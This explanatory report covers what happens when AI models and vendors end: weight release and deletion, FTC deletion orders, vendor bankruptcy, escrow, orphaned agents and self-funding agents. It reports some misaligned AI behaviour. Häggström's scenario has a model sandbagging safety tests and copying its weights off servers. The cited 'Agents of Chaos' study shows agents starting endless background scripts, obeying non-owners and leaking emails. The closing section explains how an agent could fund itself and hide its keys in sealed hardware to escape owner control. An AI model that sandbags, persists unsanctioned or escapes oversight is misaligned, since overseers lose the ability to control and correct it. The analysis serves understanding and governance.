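The main objection to releasing the weights is that OpenAI could never take them back. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users so much that it praised obviously dangerous decisions. The company was able to withdraw the update within days because everyone was using the model on its servers. If someone discovers a comparable fault in published weights, OpenAI can issue a warning, but each operator decides whether to act on it. Operators can also retrain the model to remove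 its safeguards.

The coalition argues that the danger is low because OpenAI's August 2024 safety report rated GPT-4o low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. That report came out seven months before the version the coalition wants. It also rated the model medium-risk for persuasion, the most relevant category for people who rely on a chatbot for emotional support.

Publishing GPT-4o's weights would probably add little risk of helping people with weapons or hacking, because developers have since published the weights of stronger models. The more serious danger is that someone would use it to run a companion service for lonely people without safeguards. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to refuse. Nobody can run the weights without knowing the network's design, so OpenAI would have to reveal part of how it built the model.

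These considerations favour waiting. Publishing a leading model early could cause harm that nobody can undo, but a company can store the model privately for some years and publish it once other open models have similar abilities. Waiting only helps users if the company keeps the weights in the meantime. The July coalition also asked OpenAI to at least promise not to delete GPT-4o if it had not decided whether to publish it. That promise would cost OpenAI very little. QbitAI reported that the company had not replied as of October 11.

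Public demand for publishing the weights is also much smaller than demand for the old service. By that date, 23,930 people had signed a petition to keep GPT-4o available in ChatGPT and to developers, while 472 had signed the February petition to publish its weights. Most supporters seem to want the familiar app back, and publishing the weights would not restore it.

### When destruction might be safer

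Häggström accepts that there is a considerable case for preservation but thinks Anthropic overlooked a serious danger. Companies test their models before release, yet users and researchers often discover new abilities months later, and a sufficiently capable model might deliberately underperform on the tests. Häggström imagines that a widely used Claude model turns out to be extremely good at designing biological weapons, breaking into computers or improving itself. Anthropic would have to shut it down at once. If the company kept the weights, someone might steal them, or the model or another AI might copy them off Anthropic's servers. Since Häggström finds this situation plausible, he concludes that Anthropic should not have made its promise.

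A reader replied that Anthropic could move the weights to a high-security site with no connection to outside networks. Safety researchers could study the model there for a limited time to learn how it became dangerous, and the company would delete it on a date set in advance. Anthropic has promised to preserve its weights but not to keep them online, so only the deletion would break its promise. After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI quarantined an internal model's weights instead of deleting them.

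Isolating the weights is hard if researchers are to run the model, because the site then needs its own chips and trusted staff, any of whom could smuggle out a copy. A deletion date offers no protection if the company can keep postponing it. For a model that could help someone start a pandemic, even a small yearly chance of theft might outweigh everything researchers would learn.

But deletion protects people less than Häggström suggests. The company must find every copy, including backups and those held by cloud partners such as AWS. If a thief already has a copy, deleting the original does not remove the threat, and it leaves defenders without a copy to study. The company could also train a similar model using the data and methods it would presumably keep.

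The most sensible rule is to preserve weights by default, with a written exception for extreme danger. *Model weight preservation* takes a similar view, finding Häggström's concern fairly compelling and arguing that a promise with safety exceptions would be more credible than an absolute one. Nobody should expect a company to keep weights it believes could kill millions of people just because it once promised to. Anthropic could say in advance what level of danger would justify deletion, who would decide and whether isolation must come first, none of which its 2025 announcement specifies.

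### When the law requires deletion

Governments already force companies to destroy models, but for a different reason. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and privacy rules, has ordered companies to delete models built from data they obtained or used improperly. The model has to be deleted because a company that deleted only the data could still profit from what the model had learned from it.

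An early case involved Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. In January 2021, the FTC alleged that the company had misled users about its use of facial recognition and had kept users' photos after they closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, along with any facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos, and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

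The FTC has used the same remedy in other settings. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a complaint that its Kurbo weight-loss app had collected data from children without their parents' permission. The company agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it. In 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance in its shops, after the FTC accused it of wrongly flagging customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid also had to delete the images and any models built from them, and tell outside companies that had received the images to do the same.

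These orders concerned fairly small, specialised systems. A general-purpose language model is trained on trillions of words, and developers have no reliable way to remove the influence of a few unlawful sources from the finished weights. A regulator would have to either let the company keep a model trained partly on unlawful data or order it to destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars and has millions of users. Copyright owners have already asked courts to order destruction. In its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the *New York Times* requested it for all models that incorporate its articles.

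Such an order would override a voluntary promise like Anthropic's. It would be easier to enforce against a company that kept its weights private, because a company that has published its weights can delete only its own copies.

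## What happens when an AI vendor goes out of business?

Unlike a company that retires a model, an insolvent vendor may not get to choose when its service ends. Lawyers know much more about failed software companies than about failed AI companies. *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, found virtually no cases showing how US courts will treat AI assets in bankruptcy, so lawyers have to apply older rules to new kinds of property.

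### From the first unpaid bill to the sale

The start-up behind the furniture maker's purchasing agent pays a model company and a cloud company. If it stops paying the model company, the agent's requests fail, just as they would if the model were retired. If it stops paying the cloud company, the program and the schedule stop too, and the cloud company may eventually erase the rented disk that holds the furniture maker's purchasing notes.

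In the US, a bankruptcy filing triggers an automatic stay, which freezes most attempts to collect old debts from the vendor or take control of its property. Suppliers also generally cannot cancel a contract merely because the vendor has filed for bankruptcy, even if the contract says they can (Contreras, 2022, *Bankruptcy and Insolvency Issues*). But someone still has to pay for computing used after the filing.

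The type of bankruptcy matters a great deal to customers. In Chapter 11, the company keeps operating while it renegotiates its debts, so the purchasing agent may well order glue as usual. In Chapter 7, the company stops operating and a court-appointed trustee sells its assets. The agent should then stop too, but the trustee may not know that a scheduled program is still running on a rented machine.

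The stay also binds customers. In 1987, a federal appeals court held that the company Codex had violated the stay by ending its contract with a bankrupt equipment supplier without the bankruptcy court's permission. The furniture maker should therefore get legal advice before it cancels its subscription. It can change its passwords at the timber suppliers immediately, because those accounts are its own.

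The trustee then has to work out what there is to sell. The start-up owns only its program and its business records, and has a contract for access to another company's model weights. If it had fine-tuned another company's model, it might hold the resulting files, but *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* (Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, 2026) points out that licences for the base model and the training data can restrict the sale of those files.

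A bankrupt AI company's licence to use another company's model may be worthless to a buyer, because a bankrupt company generally cannot transfer a non-exclusive copyright or patent licence without the owner's consent. Courts disagree about whether it can even keep such a licence for its own use. The Third Circuit, which includes Delaware, does not let a company keep a licence it would have no right to transfer, while the First Circuit does if the company does not actually plan to transfer it. An AI company that tries to reorganise around a licensed model may therefore need the model company's permission to survive. The law firm Baker Donelson warns in *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* that the model company could refuse or charge a high price.

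Customer data is often easier to sell than the model. US law restricts sales of personal information that would break the privacy policy in force on the day of the bankruptcy filing. A trustee who wants to make such a sale needs court approval after an independent privacy ombudsman has reviewed it. The genetic testing company 23andMe went through this process in 2025, when it sold the data of millions of customers to a nonprofit affiliated with its founder. But the rule covers only what individuals disclose when they buy something for personal or household use. Two years of a furniture maker's timber prices would probably fall outside it, so the furniture maker has to rely on its contract with the vendor to keep them from a competitor.

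### What section 365(n) gives a customer

A trustee can keep the valuable contracts and reject the rest. Rejection counts as a breach, so the customer can claim damages, but it has to seek payment alongside the other creditors.

A vendor's bankruptcy used to be dangerous for companies that depended on its licensed technology. In 1985, an appeals court let a bankrupt metal finishing company reject a licence it had granted to Lubrizol, so that it could sell or license the same process at a better price. Lubrizol had already paid a significant amount for the licence. Technology companies protested, and in 1988 the U.S. Congress added section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code.

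Cooley's *Section 365(n) of the United States Bankruptcy Code* (2008) reproduces the full text of that section. If a bankrupt vendor's trustee rejects a licence to intellectual property, the customer can treat the contract as over, or keep its rights to the property for the rest of the contract and any extension it is entitled to. A customer that keeps its rights must continue paying royalties and cannot deduct money the vendor owes it from them. On written request, the trustee must also hand over the intellectual property, but only "to the extent provided in such contract" or in a supplementary agreement.

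Keeping the rights can be expensive. Prize Frize, which owned the technology for a French fry vending machine, licensed it for $1.25 million plus a percentage of sales. After Prize Frize filed for bankruptcy, the licensee stopped paying its monthly instalments and blamed a design defect. An appeals court ruled in 1994 that the instalments were royalties, regardless of their name in the contract. To keep the licence, the licensee had to pay $350,000 in arrears and another $400,000 over the following months.

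Section 365(n) could help a customer that runs a vendor's model on its own servers. Baker Donelson thinks a licence to secret weights probably qualifies, because the Code's definition of intellectual property includes trade secrets. However, the vendor must have taken reasonable steps to keep the weights secret, which may be hard to show if it cut its security staff. The law firm Finnegan notes that rejection also frees the vendor from its duties to provide maintenance, support and new releases, so the customer would have to manage without them.

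A customer of a hosted service gains much less. It has usually bought access, which may not count as a licence to intellectual property. Even if a court accepted that it did, section 365(n) expressly excludes any right to make the vendor perform the contract, so the trustee would not have to keep the servers running. The standard contract for a hosted service also does not entitle the customer to a copy of the software or the weights, so the furniture maker could end up with a right to use a program it has no copy of.

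It makes a big difference whether the customer has its own copy of the software. When the software company Inslaw went bankrupt in 1985, the US Department of Justice kept using Inslaw's case-tracking program, already installed on its computers. Inslaw argued that this violated the automatic stay. An appeals court disagreed in 1991, leaving Inslaw to pursue any claim for breach of contract separately. A customer whose software runs on the vendor's servers cannot simply keep using it like this.

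The United Kingdom has no equivalent of section 365(n). Under the Insolvency Act 1986, a liquidator can disclaim an unprofitable contract, leaving the customer to claim for its losses. An administrator, who runs a company while trying to rescue or sell it, can let the company stop performing the contract. But the Act generally prevents suppliers of hosting or data processing from making an administrator pay old bills as a condition of continued service, although they can require the administrator to personally guarantee new ones. A few more weeks of service while the administrator looks for a buyer could help the furniture maker more than an American licensee's right to keep using the software, because the furniture maker has no copy of it.

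### Moxie, the AI Pin and Builder.ai

Moxie, an AI companion robot for children, cost about $800, according to Aftermath. In December 2024, its maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing for financial reasons and that every Moxie would probably stop working within days, as Axios reported in *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). Parents had to explain to their children why the robot was about to stop talking.

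The language model behind the Moxie robot's conversation ran in the cloud, not on the robot. KidFilter, a program that checked that conversations stayed on suitable topics, also ran in the cloud, according to HotHardware's *AI Robot Maker Pulls The Plug Forcing Children To Deal With Loss*. The Mozilla Foundation's privacy review *Moxie Robot* identifies OpenAI as the source of the conversational AI. The children were therefore losing access to the model because the robot's maker had failed, even though the model's maker was still in business.

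Popular Science reported in *'I love you… goodbye'* that parents offered to pay much higher subscription fees, and some suggested buying the company. OpenMoxie, a program developed by former Embodied engineers, saved some of the robots by replacing the company's servers with one on a family's own computer. The company also planned to publish the source code, according to OSnews.

Embodied's servers stayed up until January 30, 2025, about seven weeks after the announcement. The delay was crucial because each robot needed a software update before the shutdown to connect to a home server. According to Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?*, robots that missed the update cannot use OpenMoxie. A Moxie that was switched off throughout those weeks is probably permanently unusable.

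For the others, OpenMoxie preserves features such as daily missions and reading activities, but a parent has to act as system administrator. *OpenMoxie Release*, the engineers' letter to owners, says there is no customer support and directs people to a Reddit forum. KidFilter had run in Embodied's cloud, so any equivalent protection now has to come from the home server or the model company. The rescue also needed engineers willing to help after their employer failed, and permission to publish code that a trustee might have preferred to sell.

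Humane's customers did worse, although their vendor found a buyer. Humane sold the AI Pin, a $699 voice assistant worn on clothing. In February 2025, HP agreed to buy parts of the company for $116 million (Nolan, 2025, *HP is acquiring parts of AI Pin startup Humane for $116 million*). HP did not take on the Pin. According to TechSpot, it got Humane's CosmOS software, more than 300 patents and patent applications, and some of its staff.

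Humane's AI Pins were due to lose their connection to the company's servers at 3 p.m. Eastern time on February 28, 2025, about ten days after news of the shutdown, according to Firstpost's *Humane AI, formed by ex-Apple engineers, to shut down AI pin* (2025). Digital Trends reported that Humane offered refunds only for Pins shipped on or after November 15, 2024.

Humane sold its assets to HP rather than going bankrupt, but many liquidations end the same way. Consumer Reports' *Should Humane's Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?* argues that buying the assets instead of the company gave HP a stronger legal argument that it owed Pin owners nothing. The software and patents were valuable to HP, while the servers and security updates were a continuing expense. Unless a contract or statute makes someone responsible for existing customers, a buyer has a strong financial incentive not to support them.

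The most prominent bankruptcy of an AI company so far is that of Builder.ai, which sold app development. Its parent company, Engineer.ai Corp., filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on June 2, 2025, and the case proceeded under Chapter 7. It mainly concerned alleged fraud and exaggerated claims about AI. Chafetz and colleagues cite press reports that questioned whether human programmers had been doing the work by hand. The case settled almost nothing about what happens to model weights, but it does show customers the risk that a vendor's supposed AI consists largely of its staff. If so, there may be no working model for a trustee to sell or a customer to take over.

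### Abandonware and closed game servers

People still have copies of some software after its vendor disappears. Abandonware is software that nobody sells or supports any more but is still under copyright. In the US, copyright in a program published by a company in 2025 lasts through 2120. If the company dissolves, its rights may pass to a creditor or buyer who has forgotten about them, and people who want to copy or repair the program may find nobody to ask for permission.

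The rules have been tested most thoroughly on video games, because many games contact the publisher's server before they start. US law normally prohibits breaking a digital lock on a copyrighted work, even for someone who bought a copy. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and one has covered games whose servers have closed since 2015.

The exemption applies when the publisher has shut down a server that a game needs to authenticate players. The publisher must have announced the end of support, or the server must have been down for at least six months. Owners may then modify a lawfully acquired game to play it on their own machine. Libraries, archives and museums may also restore such games for preservation, but only for use on their premises. In 2024, the Copyright Office rejected a request to let them give researchers remote access to games that are no longer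 on sale. The exemption does not require publishers to release any server code.

European campaigners asked for a duty of that kind for video games. After Ubisoft shut down its racing game *The Crew* in 2024, locking out everyone who had bought it, the Stop Killing Games campaign launched a European citizens' initiative, a formal petition for new EU law, to require publishers to leave games playable when support ends. The initiative collected over 1.29 million valid signatures and reached the required thresholds in 24 member states, according to the European Commission (2026).

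The European Commission rejected the "Stop Destroying Videogames" initiative on June 16, 2026. It said that a legal obligation to keep games playable "would not be proportionate", and planned talks by the end of the year on a voluntary industry code, according to The Express Tribune's *Stop Killing Games campaign falls short as EU rejects proposal* (2026). In its formal reply, *On the European Citizens' Initiative (ECI) 'Stop Destroying Videogames'* (2026), the Commission confirmed that EU consumer law does not require companies to keep digital content usable after they stop supplying it. That statement covers digital services in general, so it applies to discontinued chatbots too.

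The campaign then turned to the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law that the Commission proposed on November 11. Game preservation is not among its headline measures, according to *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026), but campaigners plan to ask members of the European Parliament to add it. *Stop Killing Videogames* (Rodriguez-Amat, 2026) describes a stricter California bill that would make publishers offer an offline mode, community servers or a similar solution when they discontinue a game, unless security or legal reasons made this impossible. A state Senate committee passed the bill on June 29, 2026.

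Moxie's case closely resembles that of abandoned games, because families had bought a device that worked only with a remote server, and volunteers replaced the server. An open-weight model is even easier to keep running than most abandoned games, because users already have the file and usually a licence to run it. Some of these licences have conditions, such as a limit on monthly users.

The comparison with games does not hold for models that run only on the vendor's servers. A game's owner has most of the program at home and needs permission to remove a lock. An exemption like the American one would not help someone who used a hosted model, because they have no file to unlock. A volunteer can often host an old game on a cheap computer, but a large model may need eight specialised chips. A capable model might also be more dangerous if strangers run it without its safeguards, which is not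 a concern with an old racing game.

### What a usable escrow deposit contains

Customers can prepare for a vendor's failure through escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the software and releases it when stated conditions are met. Baker Donelson reports that escrow of model weights is becoming more common as more AI vendors fail. But traditional software escrow has a mixed record. Contreras quotes the lawyer Heather Meeker, who says vendors often document their code poorly and fail to update their deposits. She considers it "nearly impossible" to capture a cloud service properly in escrow.

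Depositing only the model's weights would repeat these mistakes. The deposit should allow an engineer who has never spoken to the vendor to restore the service, so it needs to contain at least six things.

| Item | What it does | What happens if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Make up the model, including any fine-tuned adjustments | There is nothing to run |
| Tokenizer | Converts text into the numbers the model reads, and back again | The model produces nonsense |
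| Serving code | Defines the network's design and runs it on particular chips | Engineers have to rebuild the software around the weights |
| Instructions | Tell the model how to behave, and tell engineers how to set it up | The model works but acts like a different product |
| Safety filters | Check requests and answers outside the model | Users lose protections such as KidFilter |
| Tests | Compare the restored system's answers with known good ones | Nobody can tell whether the restoration worked |

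The escrow company should restore the system on clean machines after every major update and run the tests. The deposit should not include customers' passwords, because anyone who received it could use them.

Many vendors cannot deposit a complete system because they do not own all of it. The start-up that supplies the furniture maker can hand over its program and instructions, but not the model company's weights. While the model company is still in business, the furniture maker could work around this by opening its own account there and connecting the released program to it.

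### What triggers release, and who pays afterwards?

Vendors rarely object to releasing an escrow deposit if they enter Chapter 7 or stop trading. They resist other triggers, such as a Chapter 11 filing, poor maintenance or a takeover. Even after a trigger occurs, a cautious escrow company will usually wait for a court order if the vendor objects. That could take months, and a workshop that relies on an agent to order its glue could run out in days. A better trigger for a hosted agent would be something anyone can observe, such as seven consecutive days without service, with fast arbitration if the vendor disputes it.

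Section 365(n) preserves only the rights that a customer had before the bankruptcy, so Meeker recommends that the vendor grant the licence when it signs the contract but allow the customer to use it only after release. A promise to grant a licence later may be harder to enforce. Section 365(n) also protects supplementary agreements such as escrow contracts, according to the Virginia state technology agency VITA.

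Customers usually pay the escrow fee, since a vendor close to bankruptcy may not prioritize it. The fee covers storage and paperwork but not the cost of running the model. At the earlier example's price of $210,000 a year for eight chips, 40 customers sharing one installation would each pay $5,250 a year, not counting engineers' salaries. If only four stayed, each would pay $52,500. Customers could prepay three months of hosting, about $52,500 in total, into a trust account outside the vendor's control, because the vendor's creditors might get the money if it were in the vendor's own account.

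Giving every customer the weights would also be risky if the model were powerful. Suppose 500 customers each received a copy, and each independently had a 1% chance of leaking it within a year. The chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. After a leak, as with published weights, nobody could recall the model or keep its safeguards in place. Wide release would undermine the secrecy that gives the weights their legal protection, so creditors hoping to sell them would have reason to object.

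For a powerful model, it would be safer to release the deposit to one host that the vendor and customers approved in advance. Customers would keep access to the model without receiving the file, and the host could maintain the filters and withdraw the model if someone discovered a serious fault. The host would need good security, a source of funding and clear rules about who could order a shutdown. A small model that sorts invoices could be released to every customer with far less risk.

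A firm with a dozen employees is unlikely to pay for any of this just to buy timber. It would do better to keep current copies of its purchasing notes and the agent's instructions, and a list of every account the agent can access. It could then cancel the old passwords on the day the start-up closed and set up a replacement agent with another vendor.

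## Why do agents keep running after their owners have left?

Companies had trouble switching off forgotten machines long before they had AI agents. Koomey and Taylor (2015), in *New data supports finding that 30 percent of servers are ‘Comatose’*, studied servers that draw electricity but do no useful work. Of the nearly 4,000 physical servers they examined at North American companies, 30% had delivered no information or computing services for at least six months. They left out servers waiting to go into use.

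*Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux* (Koomey and Taylor, 2017) widened the sample to about 16,000 servers, using data from 2014 and 2015. A server counted as comatose if it had shown no network, user, connection, memory or processor activity for six months or more. Where companies had not yet tackled the problem, about a quarter of the servers and about 30% of the virtual machines (simulated computers that share a physical one) were comatose. Virtual machines resemble agents more closely than physical servers do, because people can create them in minutes and they take up no floor space.

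These shares are rough. All the data came from customers of TSO Logic, a company that sold software for finding idle servers, and its customers may have been better or worse managed than most. Koomey and Taylor warn against drawing precise conclusions without much larger samples. The 2017 report also describes a six-month recording period but divides it into 5,760 intervals of 15 minutes, which add up to only 60 days. If the recording lasted 60 days, a server that runs one report a quarter could have counted as comatose.

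### Why nobody switches off an idle server

According to Koomey and Taylor, few companies could identify their comatose servers, and many did not know how many servers they had. Without an inventory, an administrator who finds an unfamiliar server has no record of who owns it, and the people who used it may have moved on without telling anyone.

Switching off a server to see what happens is risky. Koomey and Taylor point out that processor and memory readings cannot establish that a server is idle, so someone has to trace the traffic that reaches it. An administrator who unplugs the payroll system by mistake will hear about it within hours, but probably no one will complain about a useless server left running. *The Case of the Zombie Servers*, from the American environmental group NRDC, likewise attributes the problem to ignorance and fear of the consequences.

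Koomey and Taylor also blame incentives. If one department runs the servers and another pays for the electricity, the first saves nothing by switching a machine off. Koomey said in CIO's *1 in 3 data center servers is a zombie* that the problem was more about management than technology.

The 2017 report gives some evidence for this view. At the four sites with data for both years, the share of comatose servers fell from 34% to 8% after managers saw how many servers were idle. There was no comparison group, but such a large drop suggests that companies can remove most idle servers once someone has counted them.

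### How an agent outlasts its maker's job

Agents are even easier to lose track of than servers. Someone in sales can build one without a purchase order or help from IT. An agent that runs for a few seconds a week adds almost nothing to any bill, so finance has no reason to ask about it. Unlike a comatose server, which by definition does nothing, a forgotten agent may still be sending emails and placing orders.

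The underlying cause is that companies manage people's accounts and programs' accounts separately. In the usual routine Google Cloud describes, a company creates an employee's account when they join, updates it when they change departments, and suspends or deletes it when they leave. Service accounts, which programs use, belong to no particular employee, so this routine doesn't cover them. This is deliberate, and *Google Cloud Best practices for using service accounts in deployment pipelines* (2022) lists as an advantage that automated software keeps working after its author has left the organisation.

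Suppose the furniture maker's office manager builds a second agent, which emails customers about overdue invoices every Friday. She has full access to the accounts, so the key she creates for the agent in the accounting program lets it read everything she can. She sets its schedule on a cloud service.

Suppose an employee sets up an agent that checks her firm's invoice records every Friday and asks customers to pay their unpaid bills. The agent runs on a cloud service's timer and reads the records with a key she created. In March she takes another job, and the firm closes her login the same evening. In many programs, a key like hers keeps working after its creator's login closes. The cloud service has no information about who works at the firm, so the timer keeps running. In May her successor moves the invoices to new software, and the old records stop changing. Every Friday the agent now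 asks customers to pay bills that they settled weeks ago.

Whether an agent survives its maker's departure depends mostly on how it gets access.

| How the agent gets access | What happens when the maker's account closes |
|---|---|
| The maker's own login | The agent loses access |
| A connection the maker authorised from that login | The agent fails, sometimes only when the connection next needs renewal |
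| A key stored in the agent's settings | The agent keeps its access until the key expires or someone cancels it |
| An identity of its own | The agent keeps its access until an administrator removes it |

Many agents run under an employee's login. Token Security, which sells security software for AI agents, reports in *The Agentic Pulse* that 68.6% of the agents it found at its customers run on employees' computers. These agents, such as the coding tools Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, use the employee's credentials, so other systems cannot tell them apart from the employee. When the employer closes the login and takes back the laptop, the agent stops, but any separate key in its settings files stays valid.

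Microsoft's *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization* explains that automations can fail if they rely on a departed user's connections. This accidental shutdown is useful when an agent has been forgotten, but it is a fault when people still need the agent. Microsoft also advises against giving agents ordinary user accounts, partly because routine cleanup after staff changes can wrongly remove an agent's access. Companies therefore have good reason to give important agents their own identities, but doing so removes the accidental shutdown that could stop those agents if they are later forgotten.

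Microsoft tries to keep each agent connected to someone responsible for it by requiring a sponsor for each agent identity. In Copilot Studio, its tool for making agents with little code, it records an agent's creator as the sponsor. This helps only if the record stays accurate, and Microsoft warns that an agent can become orphaned even when its owner just changes roles.

According to Semperis, a security company, Microsoft's overview page counts agents whose sponsor's account has been deleted, but not those whose sponsor's account is only disabled. Many employers disable a leaver's account first and delete it later, so in the meantime the agent appears to have a sponsor. When a departing sponsor's agents pass automatically to a new sponsor, the new sponsor isn't told unless the company has set up notifications, according to Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver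 Scenarios*. The new sponsor may then be responsible for an agent without knowing that it exists.

Several programs sometimes share one service account, so administrators may fear that removing it will break something. Google Cloud notes that when a company shuts down one of those programs, it may be unclear whether the others still need the account. Audit logs don't resolve this, because they show which account acted but not which program used it. An administrator can temporarily disable the account to see what fails, but must be willing to risk disrupting a program that is still in use.

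### Sub-agents and the keys they hold

On a large job, a parent agent often divides the work, starts sub-agents to do the parts, and gives them the access they need. Some software stops these sub-agents when the parent stops, but they may keep running if they run as separate sessions or on another company's servers.

*Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026), a commentary from CodeX, Stanford Law School's legal technology centre, argues that shutting down an agent may not stop the work it has handed to others. It criticises a 55-page guide to managing the risks of AI agents from the University of California, Berkeley. According to the commentary, the guide's shutdown advice assumes a single agent, whereas a real one may already have delegated tasks, distributed keys and started parallel work. "Killing the parent does not recall the children," it says. The technical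 point is sound, but the commentary argues from how such systems work, describes no actual incident, and promotes its author's own list of 48 controls as the remedy.

If a parent agent starts three sub-agents and each of those starts three more, stopping the parent can leave twelve agents running. They may keep searching, buying or writing files for a parent that no longer collects the results. Anyone who wants to stop them has to know they exist, and the only list may have been in the parent's memory.

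Google Cloud says its access tokens work for any program that holds them, so a sub-agent can use its parent's token. Many such tokens expire within hours, but an ordinary key may never expire. Token Security warns that sub-agents sharing one identity all inherit its full permissions, which is dangerous while they run. However, an administrator can cut them all off by disabling that identity. Sub-agents with their own keys can each do less damage, but the administrator has to find and cancel every key.

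### Two weeks with six agents

The most detailed observations of agents leaving work running come from Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to email, chat, files and a schedule. Four agents used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, where it was allowed to run commands. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave. The study aimed to find which failures could happen and did not measure how often they do.

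In one test, a researcher asked Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, to write the time of its last check into a file and watch whether the file went out of date. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported "Setup Complete!" When asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed the problems, including that the scripts would be hard to stop later, but it left the two scripts running and offered to build a bigger version.

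In another test, a researcher told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to reply to each other's messages. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments vendors charge for. Flux also scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the exchange would have cost 60 cents, too little for anyone to notice on a bill.

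Not every attempt worked. When the researchers simply asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing changed, it waited about three minutes and stopped. But when a process did become permanent, it began as a small request from someone with no authority over the machine. The owner had not asked for it or set an end date. If the owner had then left, a successor would have found scripts with no record of why they were there.

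The agents were also poor at distinguishing their owners from other people. Shapira and colleagues found that the agents complied with most requests from non-owners, though they refused some that looked suspicious. One agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails. An orphaned agent that behaves this way would be open to instructions from anyone able to message it, with no owner checking what it had agreed to.

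Asking an agent to stop does not reliably end it. Under pressure from a researcher, the agent Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it answered again whenever someone new addressed it. It had no way to halt its own program.

### How many forgotten agents are there?

Nobody appears to have published an independent count of orphaned agents. The most specific figure comes from a vendor, Token Security, which reports that 65.4% of the "agentic chatbots" it found at its customers had gone unused since their creation but still had active access. These are chatbots that employees have connected to company systems, such as custom versions of ChatGPT. Token Security gives no sample size and sells a product for finding such agents. An unused chatbot also isn't necessarily orphaned, because its maker may still work at the company and have lost interest in it.

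Its chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, says in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* that many companies treat agents as disposable experiments, and that ownership is unclear because ordinary business staff often create them. This explanation is plausible and resembles what happened with virtual machines, but it is also a sales argument.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. 21% said their organisation had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. Token Security paid for this survey too and helped write the questions, though the association analysed the answers. The 82% is a share of respondents and doesn't measure how many agents each one found. An agent unknown to the security team may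 still have an attentive owner in another department.

Agent platform vendors could produce better numbers, since they can see when an agent last ran and whether its maker's account is still open. But Microsoft's (2026) industry figures cover only agents in use during the last 28 days of November 2025, so they exclude dormant ones.

### Are most forgotten agents harmless?

Even if all these figures are correct, the danger could be small. Token Security's own report says that agentic chatbots act only when a person prompts them, so one that nobody has opened has never done anything. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents very rarely took the initiative, even when told to act autonomously, and that scheduled jobs often failed to start. Microsoft also leaves any user account paired with an agent in the directory after an administrator deletes the agent's identity, but that account can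 no longer sign in.

The sceptic is probably right about most forgotten agents. However, the evidence from Shapira and colleagues will soon be out of date, because they used early software and its developers were already fixing the scheduling faults. An idle agent can also be dangerous. Token Security found that 28.8% of agentic chatbots were open to everyone in the organisation, and anyone who can open a chatbot can use whatever access it has. It also found that 51% of the chatbots' connections to outside services used fixed keys, which an intruder could copy and use without running the agent.

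Koomey and Taylor similarly argued that comatose servers give intruders a way in because they are unlikely to have the latest security fixes. Neither they nor Token Security counted break-ins by this route. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 65% of respondents reported an incident involving an agent in the past year, but the published results do not separate forgotten agents from those in daily use, so the size of the risk from dormant access is unknown.

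Even a few forgotten agents can take many unsupervised actions. If a company has 1,000 forgotten agents and only 50 still run, once a week each, those 50 carry out 2,600 unsupervised runs a year. Unlike self-funding agents, they run on the company's money, so the company can stop them once it finds them. It would do best to look first for agents that run on a timer or respond to incoming messages, and that can spend money, change records or write to customers. The furniture maker's invoice agent would be a high priority, but it costs only pennies a week, so the firm probably won't notice it until a customer complains.

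## Can an agent survive without an owner or a vendor?

A self-funding agent pays its own bills, so unlike the furniture maker's invoice agent, it doesn't stop when its owner stops paying. Developers have been trying to build such agents since at least 2024, but most of those with public results have run out of money or relied on people to keep giving them more.

To run without an owner or a vendor, an agent needs a model, computing power, money (or some other way to get computing) and keys that nobody else controls.

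### Wallets, computing markets and sealed hardware

Holding money is the easy part. A bank opens accounts only for people and companies it can identify, but any program can create a blockchain wallet, which is essentially a pair of cryptographic keys. The blockchain lets any person or program with the private key spend the money. Many agents hold stablecoins, tokens that the issuing company promises to exchange for a dollar each.

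Computing is harder to buy, because large cloud companies normally want a named customer with a payment card. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes newer markets where data centres and hobbyists rent out spare machines for cryptocurrency, without a company having to approve the buyer. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026), a speculative design for agents that carry out dead people's wishes, reports that Venice.ai sells answers from open-weight models without requiring an account. An agent can therefore pay per request for both the use of a model and the computing to run it.

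Some of these markets may not be real. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026) describes Moltbunker, a network advertised as a place for agents to run and copy themselves, as probably a scam, but says a working equivalent could plausibly appear within a year.

An agent needs special hardware to keep its keys private. On an ordinary rented machine, the operator could copy the agent's private key and take its money. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that hides a program and its data from the rest of the machine and its administrator. If the agent creates its key there and the program never releases it, nobody else can spend the money, though the operator can still turn the machine off.

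A wallet alone gives an agent little independence. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey from the academic research group IC3, points out that programs could already use ordinary financial services and that operators can still shut down the model or servers behind an agent with a wallet.

### Four levels of independence

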